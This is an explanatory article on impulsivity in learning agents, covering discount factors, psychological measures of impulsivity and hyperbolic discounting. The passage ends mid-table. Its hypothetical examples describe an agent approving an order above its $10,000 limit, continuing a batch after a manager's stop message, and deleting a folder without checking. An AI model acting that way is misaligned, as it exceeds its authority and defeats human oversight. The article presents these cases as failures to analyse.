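# Impulsivity and inhibitory control in artificial agents

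## What counts as impulsive in a learning agent

Impulsivity in an artificial agent is a tendency to take a reward too soon, act too soon, or go ahead with an action that the agent should have held back or stopped. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives consequences. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and programs that answer a company's mail.

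The term "impulsivity" comes from psychology. *Clarifying the Role of Negative Emotions in the Origin and Control* repeats a common definition, which covers behaviour that is badly thought out, premature, too risky or out of place, and that often ends badly. Nobody can test a machine for all of that at once. Researchers who model impulsivity have broken it into narrower failures, and much of their modelling uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

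### Rewards, values and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn what to do. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward is just a number, such as a point for each parcel that a robot delivers. At each time step, the agent is in some situation s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation.

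A good policy has to look past the next reward, so the agent needs some estimate of what a situation is worth in the long run. That estimate is the situation's value, the total future reward the agent expects from it:

V(s) = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The subscripts count steps from now. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away adds 7.29 to the value. Many agents also store a value for each action in each situation, written Q(s, a), because they cannot work out which action leads where from situation values alone.

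The agent starts with poor estimates and improves them by noticing where they were wrong. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, for which Sutton gave the first formal results in 1988. Its one-step version has two lines:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

V(s) is the agent's old estimate of the value of the situation it has just left. The reward it then received, r, plus the discounted value of the situation it reached, γV(s′), gives a better-informed estimate of that value. The prediction error δ is the difference between the two estimates, and *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (2022) describes it as a measure of the agent's surprise. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

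Suppose a robot values a corridor at 5. It walks through, receives no reward, and comes out at a loading bay that it values at 8. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the better-informed estimate of the corridor's value is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the error is 2.2. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the corridor's value rises to 5.22. If the bay keeps its value, repeated walks bring the corridor's value close to 7.2, even though the robot has never received a reward in the corridor.

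The agent still needs a rule for choosing actions based on their values. Under one common rule, the softmax, it picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is a "temperature". If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the agent has a 73% chance of picking the better one at a temperature of 1 and about a 98% chance at 0.25.

### Language models as agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training, some of it reinforcement learning, teaches it to give useful answers. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands, known as tool calls, to run a search, execute code or send a message, for example. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes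 its next command. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

The terms of reinforcement learning fit a language model agent imperfectly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next answer or tool call, and the policy is the network itself. Developers supplied rewards during training, but when the agent works for a customer, there is usually no reward signal and no table of values to inspect. Anyone who calls one of its choices impulsive therefore has to judge that choice against the user's goal.

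### Four failures

An agent makes an impulsive choice when it takes a smaller, sooner reward even though waiting for a larger one would serve its goal better. For example, suppose an agent buys spare parts for a factory, and a supplier offers 3% off today but has announced 20% off for next week. If the factory does not need the parts until next month and the agent buys today, the choice is impulsive.

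On another day the agent asks the warehouse for a stock count and places its order before the count comes back. Ordering was the right action, but the agent should have waited for the count. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (Michel, Garnier-Allain and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this kind of premature action in people. Participants squeeze a grip when a traffic light on a screen turns green, and they lose a little money if they squeeze too early. Those who scored as more impulsive on questionnaires responded faster because they tended to anticipate the green light, not because their senses or muscles were quicker.

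The agent also has instructions to approve routine orders and leave anything above $10,000 to a manager. After two hundred consecutive approvals, it approves an order for $14,000, which it should not have approved at any point. Withholding an action that has not begun is called action restraint. The go/no-go task tests this ability in people by asking them to press a button for a frequent signal and do nothing for a rarer one.

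An agent can also fail at action cancellation, which is stopping an action already under way. Psychologists measure this ability with the stop-signal task. For example, an agent has good grounds to start sending a batch of forty orders. After it has sent twelve, the manager writes to tell it to stop, but it sends the other twenty-eight. In software, the fault may lie outside the model. If the surrounding program passes on new messages only when a batch is complete, the model could not have responded in time.

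Premature action, failed restraint and failed cancellation together make up impulsive action.

### Risk, exploration, ignorance and speed

Several other behaviors look like these failures from outside. Risk-taking is the one psychologists most often classify as impulsivity. But risk concerns how widely the possible outcomes spread, and an agent can accept a wide spread after careful calculation. Van Baal, Hohwy and colleagues (2023), in *Fenneman, Frankenhuis, and Todd's (2022) review of formal impulsivity models*, give the example of a parent in poverty who buys lottery tickets as the best chance of sending the children to college years later.

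Exploration means trying an action that currently looks worse in order to learn about it. The softmax agent above, at a temperature of 1, takes the worse action about a quarter of the time, and a learner that never did so might never correct its early estimates. A single odd choice is therefore weak evidence of impulsivity, and an observer would want to know whether the agent still makes the same choice after ample chance to learn.

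Ignorance is harder to separate from rashness, because an agent can often find out what it doesn't know by checking. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, there is a 2% chance that someone still needs it, and replacing it would take 500 minutes of work. The expected loss is 10 minutes. If a one-minute check would settle the question, deleting without checking is rash, even in the 98% of cases where nothing goes wrong. If replacing the folder would take only ten minutes, the expected loss is 12 seconds and the check wastes time. An agent that had no way to check, and no hint that it should, was merely ignorant.

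An agent that acts quickly is not rash if the action is right. In 1990, the psychologist Scott Dickman distinguished two kinds of impulsivity in people. Dysfunctional impulsivity is a tendency to decide quickly when doing so is a mistake, and functional impulsivity is a tendency to decide quickly when doing so helps, such as when an opportunity will soon be gone. Dickman found the two largely unrelated, so a person's score on one is a poor guide to their score on the other.

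Fenneman, Frankenhuis and Todd's review of formal models, which van Baal and colleagues discuss, separates "information impulsivity" (acting without full consideration of the consequences) from "temporal impulsivity" (picking sooner outcomes over later ones). Its running example is a job search. Someone who takes the first offer loses out when good jobs are plentiful, but someone who keeps comparing when jobs are scarce may lose a lot by waiting for offers that never come. The best level of each kind of impulsivity depends on the environment, and an environment that favors one kind may not favor the other.

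In *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, van Baal, Walasek and colleagues argue that impulsivity is a lack of reflection and has nothing to do with a lack of concern for the future. A pensioner who decides to start spending the savings after long talks with financial advisers has chosen the sooner reward without being impulsive. Other people put off every pleasure out of unthinking habit and regret it afterwards. This objection to the phrase "impulsive choice" holds against anyone who counts every choice of the sooner reward as impulsive, but it has less force against the narrower definition used for the spare parts, which asks whether waiting would have served the agent's goal better. As van Baal and colleagues point out, the psychologist George Ainslie, whose 1975 work much of this literature cites, also counted the sooner reward as impulsive only where it lowered a person's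 lifetime utility. The narrower definition is also more practical for machines, since an observer can often work out which option served the goal but can less often tell how much reflection went into the choice.

### How far the measures agree in people

Impulsivity does not seem to be a single quantity. Psychologists have tested many times whether people who have trouble waiting for money also tend to have trouble stopping an action and to describe themselves as impulsive, and they have mostly found weak correlations.

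In the largest single study, *Impulsivity is a stable, measurable, and predictive psychological trait* (2024), Huang, Luan and colleagues gave 1,676 people ten questionnaires and ten behavioural tasks, which yielded 48 measures. The questionnaires agreed with each other fairly well, but the tasks correlated only weakly with each other, and many correlations between tasks and questionnaires were close to zero. An earlier meta-analysis, *Toward a theory of distinct types of "impulsive" behaviors* (2014), had found much the same. Laboratory tasks fell into four separate factors, including inhibition and impulsive decision-making, and their relations to questionnaire traits were weak to very weak. Even so, tasks and questionnaires each helped to predict problems such as gambling and substance use.

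Studies disagree on whether impulsivity, as measured by questionnaires, is related to how quickly people can stop an action. In 1997 Logan and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.315 between questionnaire impulsivity and the estimated time that 136 students needed to stop. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Some later studies also found a correlation, and others found none. Michel and colleagues tested the link again with 132 students, after exclusions, using methods that follow the field's current consensus. Their correlation was 0.044, on a different scale that usually gives somewhat smaller figures, and their data were nearly seven times as probable if the two measures were unrelated as if they were related. They tested people with no reward or threat at stake, so a link might still appear under pressure.

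Scores on delay tasks and stopping tasks also show little relation to each other when the same people do both. *Linking Cognitive Measures of Response Inhibition and Reward Sensitivity to Trait Impulsivity* tested 167 students. The share of sooner rewards they chose correlated at 0.28 with a standard questionnaire, the Barratt scale, but at −0.04 with stopping time and 0.03 with the number of failed stops. The stopping figures deserve little weight. Every stop signal came 250 milliseconds after the signal to act, and stopping time was estimated as the average reaction time minus 250, so it could only reflect how fast a student ordinarily pressed the button. The study also offers some evidence that the two kinds of impulsivity are related. The 23 students who scored high on two different questionnaires made more errors on both inhibition tasks, and chose the sooner reward more often, than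 22 who did not. *The Relationship between Impulsive Choice and Impulsive Action* provides stronger evidence that they are separate. It found that choice, action and self-report were distinct in healthy volunteers, consistent with the same project's findings in rats.

Psychologists disagree about what to conclude. *Rejecting Impulsivity as a Psychological Construct* (Strickland and Johnson, 2020) argues for dropping the concept. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychologists* (2020), Johnson compares impulsivity to being bad at basketball, which can result from being short or from being selfish with the ball, two different things. Huang and colleagues think dropping the concept goes too far. They extracted a general factor that accounted for 20% of the variation across all 48 measures, held steady over three months, and predicted habits such as impulsive buying. But the factor rests almost entirely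 on the questionnaires and explained little or none of people's behavior in the tasks, which are the part of this research that applies most directly to software.

Poor measurement could explain some of the disagreement. Tasks such as the stop-signal task are designed to produce similar results in everyone, which leaves little variation between people to correlate with other measures. When Huang and colleagues retested 196 people after three months, scores on the behavioural measures correlated with earlier scores at only 0.44 on average. Two measures with that reliability would correlate at about 0.44 even if they measured exactly the same trait. Noise therefore lowers the correlations considerably, but probably not enough to bring them near zero if the measures shared one trait.

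Applying findings about people to machines is an argument by analogy, and correlations across a population cannot settle how any single machine works. Still, the analogy supports treating waiting, withholding and stopping separately. In a person, one brain does all three, yet the measures barely correlate. A software agent has fewer reasons to show a common trait. Its patience may depend on a discount factor or on what its training rewarded, its restraint on the examples of refusal it has seen, and its ability to cancel partly on when the surrounding program delivers a message.

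The basic learning model also has no obvious parameter for impulsivity. In *Impulsivity Relates to Multi-Trial Choice Strategy in Probabilistic Reversal Learning*, Zou, Muñoz Lopez and colleagues (2022) had students learn by trial and error which of two boxes held a coin, with the correct side switching occasionally. A model with prediction errors and a softmax rule, much like the one above, reproduced the group's behavior but not the ways in which the more impulsive students differed. Similarly, a higher γ might make the purchasing agent wait for the 20% discount, but nothing in the equations gives reason to expect that it would then stop at the twelfth order.

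## Impatience as a single discount rate

The usual way to make a learning agent impatient is to lower its discount factor γ. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. This is called exponential discounting because the reward's value shrinks by the same proportion with each step of delay. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) credit the economist Paul Samuelson with introducing it in 1937.

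The discount factor γ also determines how far ahead the agent looks. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is 2 steps when γ is 0.5, 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and one 300 steps away for 5%. The horizon is measured in decisions, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. With γ at 0.99, a robot that picks ten actions a second looks about ten seconds ahead, and one that picks an action every minute looks about 100 minutes ahead.

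### A near reward against a far one

Take an agent in a corridor with a reward of 0.5 three steps away and a reward of 1.0 nine steps away, where it can have only one of them. The near reward is worth 0.5γ³ to the agent now, and the far reward is worth γ⁹. It will walk past the near reward if

γ⁹ > 0.5γ³, so γ⁶ > 0.5, so γ > 0.5^(1/6) ≈ 0.89

At a γ of 0.95, the near reward is worth 0.43 and the far reward 0.63, so the agent walks on to the far one. At 0.8 they are worth 0.26 and 0.13, and it stops at the near one. The first three steps discount both rewards equally, so only the six extra steps to the far reward affect the comparison. An agent with a constant γ therefore does not switch its preference as it gets closer to the near reward. People and animals often do, so a model of them needs a different discount curve.

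The threshold for γ depends on the task. If the far reward were sixty steps beyond the near one instead of six, γ would have to exceed 0.5^(1/60), or about 0.989. An agent with γ at 0.95 is therefore patient in the short corridor but impatient in the long one.

Prasad (2026) tried this with trained agents in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Prasad imitated seven psychiatric conditions by changing one setting for each, using γ for impulsivity. The agent was a neural network that observed a 7-by-7 patch of a grid and could turn left, turn right or move forward. It learned by proximal policy optimization, a common method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Prasad lowered γ from its normal 0.99 to 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, trained ten agents from different random seeds at each setting, and tested each agent for 40 episodes.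 The rewards were roughly three and nine steps away. In this table, the values come from the formulas above, and the last column gives the trained agents' average behavior.

| γ | Value of near reward | Value of far reward | Share of near choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

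The big jump in impulsivity comes between γ values of 0.9 and 0.8. The calculated tipping point lies between them, which is good evidence that γ drives the choice there. Prasad's abstract calls the response to every setting "graded" and monotone, but average impulsivity falls twice as γ drops, from 0.61 to 0.56 and from 1.00 to 0.94. Both dips are within the margins of error, so they may be noise. The normal agent's result is harder to dismiss, because at a γ of 0.99 the far reward is worth almost twice the near one, yet the agent took the near reward 46% of the time. Prasad does not explain this. Some runs may have settled on the near reward early in training and rarely encountered the far one. The discount factor cannot account for the result, and an observer who judged these agents by their choices alone would have called many of the patient ones impatient.

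Prasad also tried to reverse the effect by taking agents trained at the lowest γ and training five further with γ back at its normal value and five with γ still low. Those with the normal γ never chose the far reward, and the others chose it 11% of the time, with a wide margin of error. Prasad's explanation is that agents keep being rewarded for taking the near reward, so they never have the experience that would change their policy. Creating the habit was much easier, since a normal agent developed nearly the full effect after a quarter of the usual training at a low γ. Five runs are few, but they show that returning γ to normal may not correct the behavior.

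In one of Prasad's experiments, impatience made an agent safer. Prasad simulated mania by taking away reward whenever hazards were out of the agent's view, which drove it towards lava, where it died in 70% to 82% of episodes. When Prasad also lowered γ to 0.8 or 0.6, the deaths stopped. According to Prasad, reaching the lava took a series of committed steps, which a short-sighted agent would not make. Some researchers would deliberately shorten an agent's horizon for a similar reason.

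### When a larger γ does not mean more patience

With two single rewards, raising γ can only move the choice towards the later one. Once an action leads to a gain followed by a loss, that no longer holds. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. An agent at a fork can go left and receive 10 at once, or go right and receive 0, then +50, then −50. Going left is worth 10 whatever γ is. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², so the agent goes right if

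50γ − 50γ² > 10, so γ² − γ + 0.2 < 0

The agent goes right only when γ lies between the two solutions of γ² − γ + 0.2 = 0, which are (1 ± √0.2)/2, or about 0.28 and 0.72. At γ = 0.1, the gain of 50 is worth 5 and the loss 0.5, which leaves 4.5. This is less than the 10 from the left branch, so the agent goes left. At 0.5, the gain is worth 25 and the loss 12.5, which leaves 12.5, so it goes right. At 0.9, they are worth 45 and 40.5, which leaves 4.5, so it goes left again.

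Without discounting, the right-hand branch totals 0 and the left-hand branch totals 10, so left is better if the total is what matters. The most short-sighted agents choose correctly by accident, because they give little weight to the gain that would have misled them. If a developer raised γ from 0.2 to 0.6 to make the agent less impatient, it would switch to the right-hand branch.

At a second fork in the same paper, the agent behaves in the ordinary way. It chooses between 10 now and 200 after four steps of discounting, and it switches to the 200 once γ passes about 0.47. At γ = 0.5 its effective horizon is only two steps, but a large enough reward beyond that horizon can still change its choice.

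### Setting γ in practice

Developers usually want the highest total reward, but they still discount future rewards, partly for mathematical reasons. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a γ below 1 keeps the total finite in tasks that never end and makes the standard value update a contraction. This means that if two agents start with different estimates and both apply the update to every situation, the largest gap between their estimates shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Shrinking the gap to a tenth of its original size can take about 22 rounds at a γ of 0.9 and about 230 at 0.99.

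Developers often choose the discount factor γ to make learning work, even where the task gives no reason to prefer early rewards. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that γ should ideally come from the task, but that neural network agents usually perform more stably with a lower value even when the objective has no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) studied agents that adjust the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs, and found that larger values of γ helped them plan over long runs but made their learning less stable.

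Any γ above 0.89 in the corridor, or above 0.72 in the fork with the trap, gives the same choice as no discounting. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a general version of this for tasks of limited length. Each task has a critical value below 1, and the best policy under any γ above that value is also best without discounting. For a finite collection of tasks, a γ above the largest critical value works for them all. The proof shows only that a critical value exists, and that value may be very close to 1, as in the longer corridor.

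Too low a γ can lead an agent to act on too little information as well as to take the smaller reward, at least if the agent plans its own observations. If each observation takes one step, making six before a decision reduces the present value of the payoff by 47% at a γ of 0.9, but only by 6% at 0.99. The agent therefore has less reason to gather information when γ is low. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an ordinary planner with one that is also rewarded for reducing uncertainty. The two behaved identically at 0.9, but at 0.99 the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis problem and 22 points higher on a problem of choosing among uncertain options. On a simpler problem with only one kind of observation, both did well at every setting.

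Samiei and colleagues measured how much the best horizon varies between tasks. Their agents moved around a grid and kept a table of action values, and the researchers scored the agents mainly by total undiscounted reward.

| Task | Rewards | Best effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | A goal worth 40, with 40 lava cells that cost 0.1 each | 32 to 512 steps |
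| Four rooms | A jackpot worth 36 that disappears after a time limit, and eight items worth 0.5 each | 128 steps, with 32 to 128 competitive |

The best horizon also depended on the layout within a task. In the foraging task, it rose from 16 steps to 32 when the researchers spread the items more widely, and it also rose when there were fewer items to find. An agent that moves between such tasks with a fixed γ will be too short-sighted in some and may learn poorly in others.

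Samiei and colleagues propose an agent that learns its own mixture of horizons. It keeps a separate table of action values for each of several discount factors, and a small network gives each table a weight that depends on the situation:

Q_mix(s, a) = w₁(s)Q₁(s, a) + w₂(s)Q₂(s, a) + …

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each table learns with its own γ, but the agent usually takes the action with the highest mixed value. To train the weights, the method computes an undiscounted prediction error for the mixture. For example, if the mixture's value for an action is 6 and the better-informed estimate is 8, the method shifts weight towards tables that gave the action a value above 6 and away from those that gave it a value below 6.

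The researchers trained the agent on the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, using ten random seeds. Its total reward stayed between 36 and 40, about what the best single discount factor achieved on each task. It learned to reach the jackpot in every run, including some where an ordinary agent had failed using the discount factor that the mixture weighted most. It was less reliable at collecting the small items afterwards, and in five runs of the third task it gave most weight to discount factors that do poorly on that task when used alone.

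The method still relies on the researchers, who reset the agent's exploration at each change of task and gave it a learning rate they had tuned for the new task, so the agent did not have to detect the change itself. They tested the method only with tables of values, not neural networks, and did not compare it with other methods that adapt γ. In theory, a table with γ at 1 that had finished learning would also have no error by the undiscounted measure, so the method would have no basis for favoring a shorter horizon. The researchers' proof that the weights find the best horizon avoids this problem by assuming that the best horizon also has the smallest error. When the agent did favor short horizons, it was probably because the values for longer horizons were not yet accurate.

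### When impatience is correct

So far the later reward has been certain to arrive. If the agent might lose it while waiting, discounting is simply a way to account for the risk. Fedus and colleagues set out the argument, which the biologist Peter Sozou formalized in 1998. Let s(t) be the probability that the reward is still available at time t, and suppose it faces a known, constant risk λ. In any short interval, the probability falls in proportion to what remains of it:

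ds/dt = −λs, so s(t) = e^(−λt)

A reward of size r at time t therefore has an expected value of r·e^(−λt). Exponential discounting gives it a value of rγᵗ. The two agree at every delay if

γ = e^(−λ)

On this reading, γ is the chance of getting through one more step without losing the reward, and 1 − γ is the chance of losing it. In the corridor, the tipping point of 0.89 corresponds to a loss of about 11% per step. If the risk is higher than that, an agent that wants the most reward on average should take the 0.5. (If the agent doesn't know the size of the risk, the right discount curve may no longer be exponential.)

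The same calculation applies to the purchasing agent that can save 3% today or 20% in a week. Suppose the supplier might withdraw the later offer, in which case the factory pays full price. Buying today is right if 20γ⁷ is less than 3, which requires a daily γ below about 0.76. This means the supplier must have more than about a 24% chance of withdrawing the offer each day. Few suppliers are that unreliable, but an agent that has dealt with one might have good reason to buy today.

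However, an agent should count such a risk only once. If it learned its values from experience in a corridor where each reward has a 10% chance of vanishing at each step, those values already include the losses. The correct weight per step is 0.9, just enough to make the far reward worth pursuing. If the developer also sets γ to 0.9 to allow for the risk, the combined weight is 0.81 and the agent wrongly takes the near reward. This extra discounting makes more sense if the agent will face dangers that were absent from its training, and Fedus and colleagues suggest it as protection against them.

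Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, simulated agents that misjudge the risk of waiting. In their first task, agents chose between a small reward now and a larger one after a delay, which they might lose at each step. The patient agent had a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and the impulsive one 0.6. When both expected a 99% chance of keeping the larger reward at each step but the true chance was 55%, the patient agent always waited and the impulsive agent earned more. When they expected 55% and the true chance was 99%, the patient agent earned more.

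Multiplying each agent's γ by the survival chance it expected explains both results. In the risky world, the impulsive agent weighted each step of delay at 0.6 × 0.99, or 0.59, close to the true survival chance of 0.55, while the patient agent weighted it at 0.98. In the safe world, the weights were 0.33 and 0.54, and the true survival chance was 0.99. The patient agent was closer, but it too waited only about 30% of the time. The low discount factor helped in the risky world because it offset the agent's overestimate of its survival chance. Burk and Averbeck note that with accurate estimates, a γ of 1 would have earned the most in tasks like these.

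Their other two tasks tested whether the advantage extends beyond waiting for money. In one, agents guessed which color of bead was more common in an urn. Each bead they drew before guessing cost 0.10, a correct guess paid 10, and a wrong one cost 12. All the agents expected a 55% majority. When the true majority was 75%, the patient agent earned more because it drew more beads. When it was 54%, the impulsive agent earned more because the patient one kept paying for beads that provided little information. The advantage was much smaller than in the first task.

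The remaining task offered three options with unknown chances of a payoff, and sometimes replaced one with a new option. The agents expected a replacement on 8% of trials. The impulsive agent earned less when the true rate was below 6%. It earned more when the rate was above 14%, because it put less effort into learning about options that would soon be replaced. The simulations used settings chosen to expose the effect, so they show that impatience can increase earnings but not how often it does.

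Ignorance of the environment can justify a short horizon even when the agent is not too optimistic. When an agent plans with a model learned from data, the model's errors accumulate the further ahead it plans. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a 2015 proof by Jiang and colleagues that a lower γ reduces the number of policies that could be best under some version of the model. The planner then has fewer chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of an error. With little data, an intermediate γ performed best in their experiments, and the best value rose as the model improved. *POMRL* (2022) found the same pattern, and also that accurate prior knowledge of the environment lengthens the best horizon. But *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that cutting γ is not feasible if the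 only reward comes at the end of a long task, because the agent would give that reward almost no weight.

*In which environments is impulsive behavior adaptive?* (Fenneman, Frankenhuis and Todd, 2022) compares 30 formal models of impulsivity in living creatures, drawn from several disciplines. Preferring sooner rewards and acting without full information were both beneficial when interruptions were common, and when the individual was close to a critical threshold such as bankruptcy. Similarly, a robot with five steps of battery left cannot reach a charger nine steps away, however good it is. Scarcity could favor either patience or impatience, depending on its type and degree.

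Both kinds of impulsivity were beneficial when resources were predictable, so the review gives little support to the popular idea that an unpredictable world always favors impulsiveness. Acting on little information worked well in environments that never changed or changed very often, but badly in between. Burk and Averbeck's results do not contradict this, since their impulsive agents benefited when the world was more uncertain than the agents expected.

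### Telling a fault from an adaptation

A developer can read γ from an agent's training settings but can't tell from that number alone whether it is a fault. The purchasing agent's daily γ of 0.7 would be too low for a reliable supplier but about right for one that withdraws 30% of its offers each day. To judge this, the developer needs to know what the agent is supposed to maximize and over what period, how likely the later reward is to arrive, and whether the agent's value estimates already account for that risk. The developer also needs to know whether a higher γ would improve the result in practice, given the quality of the agent's model and the stability of its training.

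Behavior alone is even less informative, because a low discount factor and a pessimistic view of the future can produce identical choices, as Burk and Averbeck show. An agent with a γ of 0.9 that expects every reward to arrive values a delayed reward the same as an agent with a γ of 1 that expects a 10% chance of losing it at each step. The two agents may need different corrections, such as a different γ for the first and better information for the second.

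In their commentary on Fenneman and colleagues' review, van Baal and colleagues recommend measuring impulsivity where the best choice is known, and varying the conditions to see whether behavior changes with them. They imagine two people with equally high impulsivity scores. One has always lived with scarcity, which is assumed to make impulsiveness worthwhile, and the other was scored in times of plenty. Only the second has shown a tendency to be impulsive when the situation does not call for it.

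In the corridor, an experimenter could set the risk of losing the reward at 0%, 5% and 20% per step and give the agent time to learn each setting. If the agent takes the far reward in the first two cases and the near one in the third, its impatience is an adaptation to the risk. If it always takes the near reward, its γ may be too low, or it may still be acting on pessimism it learned elsewhere. To tell these apart, the experimenter could force the agent to walk to the far reward repeatedly at no risk, which should correct a pessimistic estimate but would leave γ unchanged. Force is needed because an agent that always stops at the near reward, like Prasad's after γ went back to normal, never learns that waiting would have been better.

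## Preference reversal and precommitment

People and animals often change their minds as a reward gets closer. Someone may plan on Monday to save Friday's bonus, then spend it on Friday. In a preference reversal of this kind, the larger, later reward looks better from a distance, and the smaller, sooner one looks better up close. The standard model of such reversals is hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward of size A that is t steps away is worth

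A/(1 + kt)

The value falls faster when k is larger. Suppose k is 0.2 and an agent can choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes ten steps later. The table shows what each reward is worth to the agent as the 50 gets closer.

| Steps until the 50 is available | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

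The agent prefers the reward of 100 until five steps before the reward of 50 becomes available, and after that it prefers the 50. The extra ten-step wait for the 100 matters less when both rewards are far away. It raises the divisor 1 + kt from 1 to 3 when the 50 is available immediately, but only from 5 to 7 twenty steps earlier.

An exponential discounter never reverses its preference because, as in the corridor, only the extra steps to the later reward affect its choice. Here the 100 is worth 2γ¹⁰ times as much as the 50 at every distance, so the agent always prefers the 100 if γ is above about 0.93 and always prefers the 50 if γ is lower. Fedus and colleagues credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that, among discount curves that depend only on the delay from the present, only exponential ones have this consistency.

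A hyperbola fits the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons better than an exponential curve does, though not perfectly. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so a single value of the discounting parameter k can't describe all of a person's choices.

### An unknown risk

A known, constant risk of losing the reward justifies exponential discounting. Sozou's 1998 paper also covers an agent that doesn't know the risk. Suppose that in half of the places a robot works, a reward has a 10% chance of vanishing at each step, and in the other half it has a 50% chance. In a new place, the reward has a 70% chance of lasting one step. If the reward lasts ten steps, the robot is almost certainly in one of the safer places, and the chance of the reward lasting one more step is about 90%. The robot should therefore discount the eleventh step much less than the first.

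The hyperbola comes from a particular belief about the risk λ, in which low risks are more probable than high ones and the average risk is k:

p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k)

For any given λ, the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible risks gives

s(t) = ∫ p(λ)e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where both integrals run from 0 to infinity. Other beliefs lead to other curves. If the agent thinks every risk between 0 and k is equally likely, for example, the curve is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

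This argument supports only part of the claim, sometimes drawn from it, that preference reversals are rational. Suppose the agent in the table starts with k at 0.2 and the rewards survive for the first twenty steps. Their survival is evidence that the risk is low. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief keeps the same form, but k falls to k/(1 + 20k), which is 0.04. The 100 is now ten steps away and worth 100/1.4, or 71, so the agent still prefers it to the 50. The agent reverses only if it keeps using a k of 0.2. If a stranger offers 50 now or 100 in ten steps, an unknown risk can justify taking the 50. It can also justify choosing the 100 when both rewards are twenty steps further off, but not switching to the 50 after waiting those twenty steps.

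### Averaging many discount factors

The same curve appears when many exponential discounters pool their values. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give to a reward t steps away is

∫ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is a hyperbola with k equal to 1. The average starts out steep because the short-sighted discounters lose interest almost immediately. It then flattens because the far-sighted ones provide nearly all the value that is left.

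For other values of k, each discount factor γ needs a weight of (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). When k is 0.2, the weight is 5γ⁴, which puts half of the total weight on factors above 0.87. Fedus and colleagues show that this calculation is equivalent to the one for an unknown risk, with γ replacing e^(−λ).

The average of a small number of discounters only roughly approximates a hyperbola. Nine factors from 0.1 to 0.9 have an average weight of 0.50 after one step, which matches the hyperbola. After ten steps their average is 0.055, compared with 0.091 for the hyperbola, and the relative gap continues to widen. The average is too low because the set lacks factors very close to 1, which matter a great deal for precommitment.

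### The µAgents model

Hyperbolic discounting is hard to combine with temporal-difference learning, which computes long-run values one step at a time. With a k of 0.2, a delay of one step multiplies a reward by 1/1.2, or 0.83. An agent that applies this factor at each of ten steps is discounting exponentially, with a γ of 0.83, and values a reward of 100 at 16 instead of the hyperbolic value of 33.

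Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, solved this by building one agent out of many small learners, which they call µAgents. The learning part of the model works as follows:

1. Each µAgent i has its own discount factor γᵢ and its own table of values Vᵢ.
2. After the agent spends d steps in situation s, receives r and moves to s′, each µAgent computes its own prediction error, δᵢ = γᵢᵈ[r + Vᵢ(s′)] − Vᵢ(s).
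3. Each µAgent corrects its own table by the usual rule, Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + αδᵢ.
4. To act, the whole agent averages the µAgents' values for each option and, apart from some early exploration, picks options with probabilities proportional to those averages.

Two µAgents are enough to produce a reversal. The table shows how they value the 50 and the 100 at the moment of choice and twenty steps earlier.

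| Reward | µAgent with γ = 0.5 | µAgent with γ = 0.99 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 now | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
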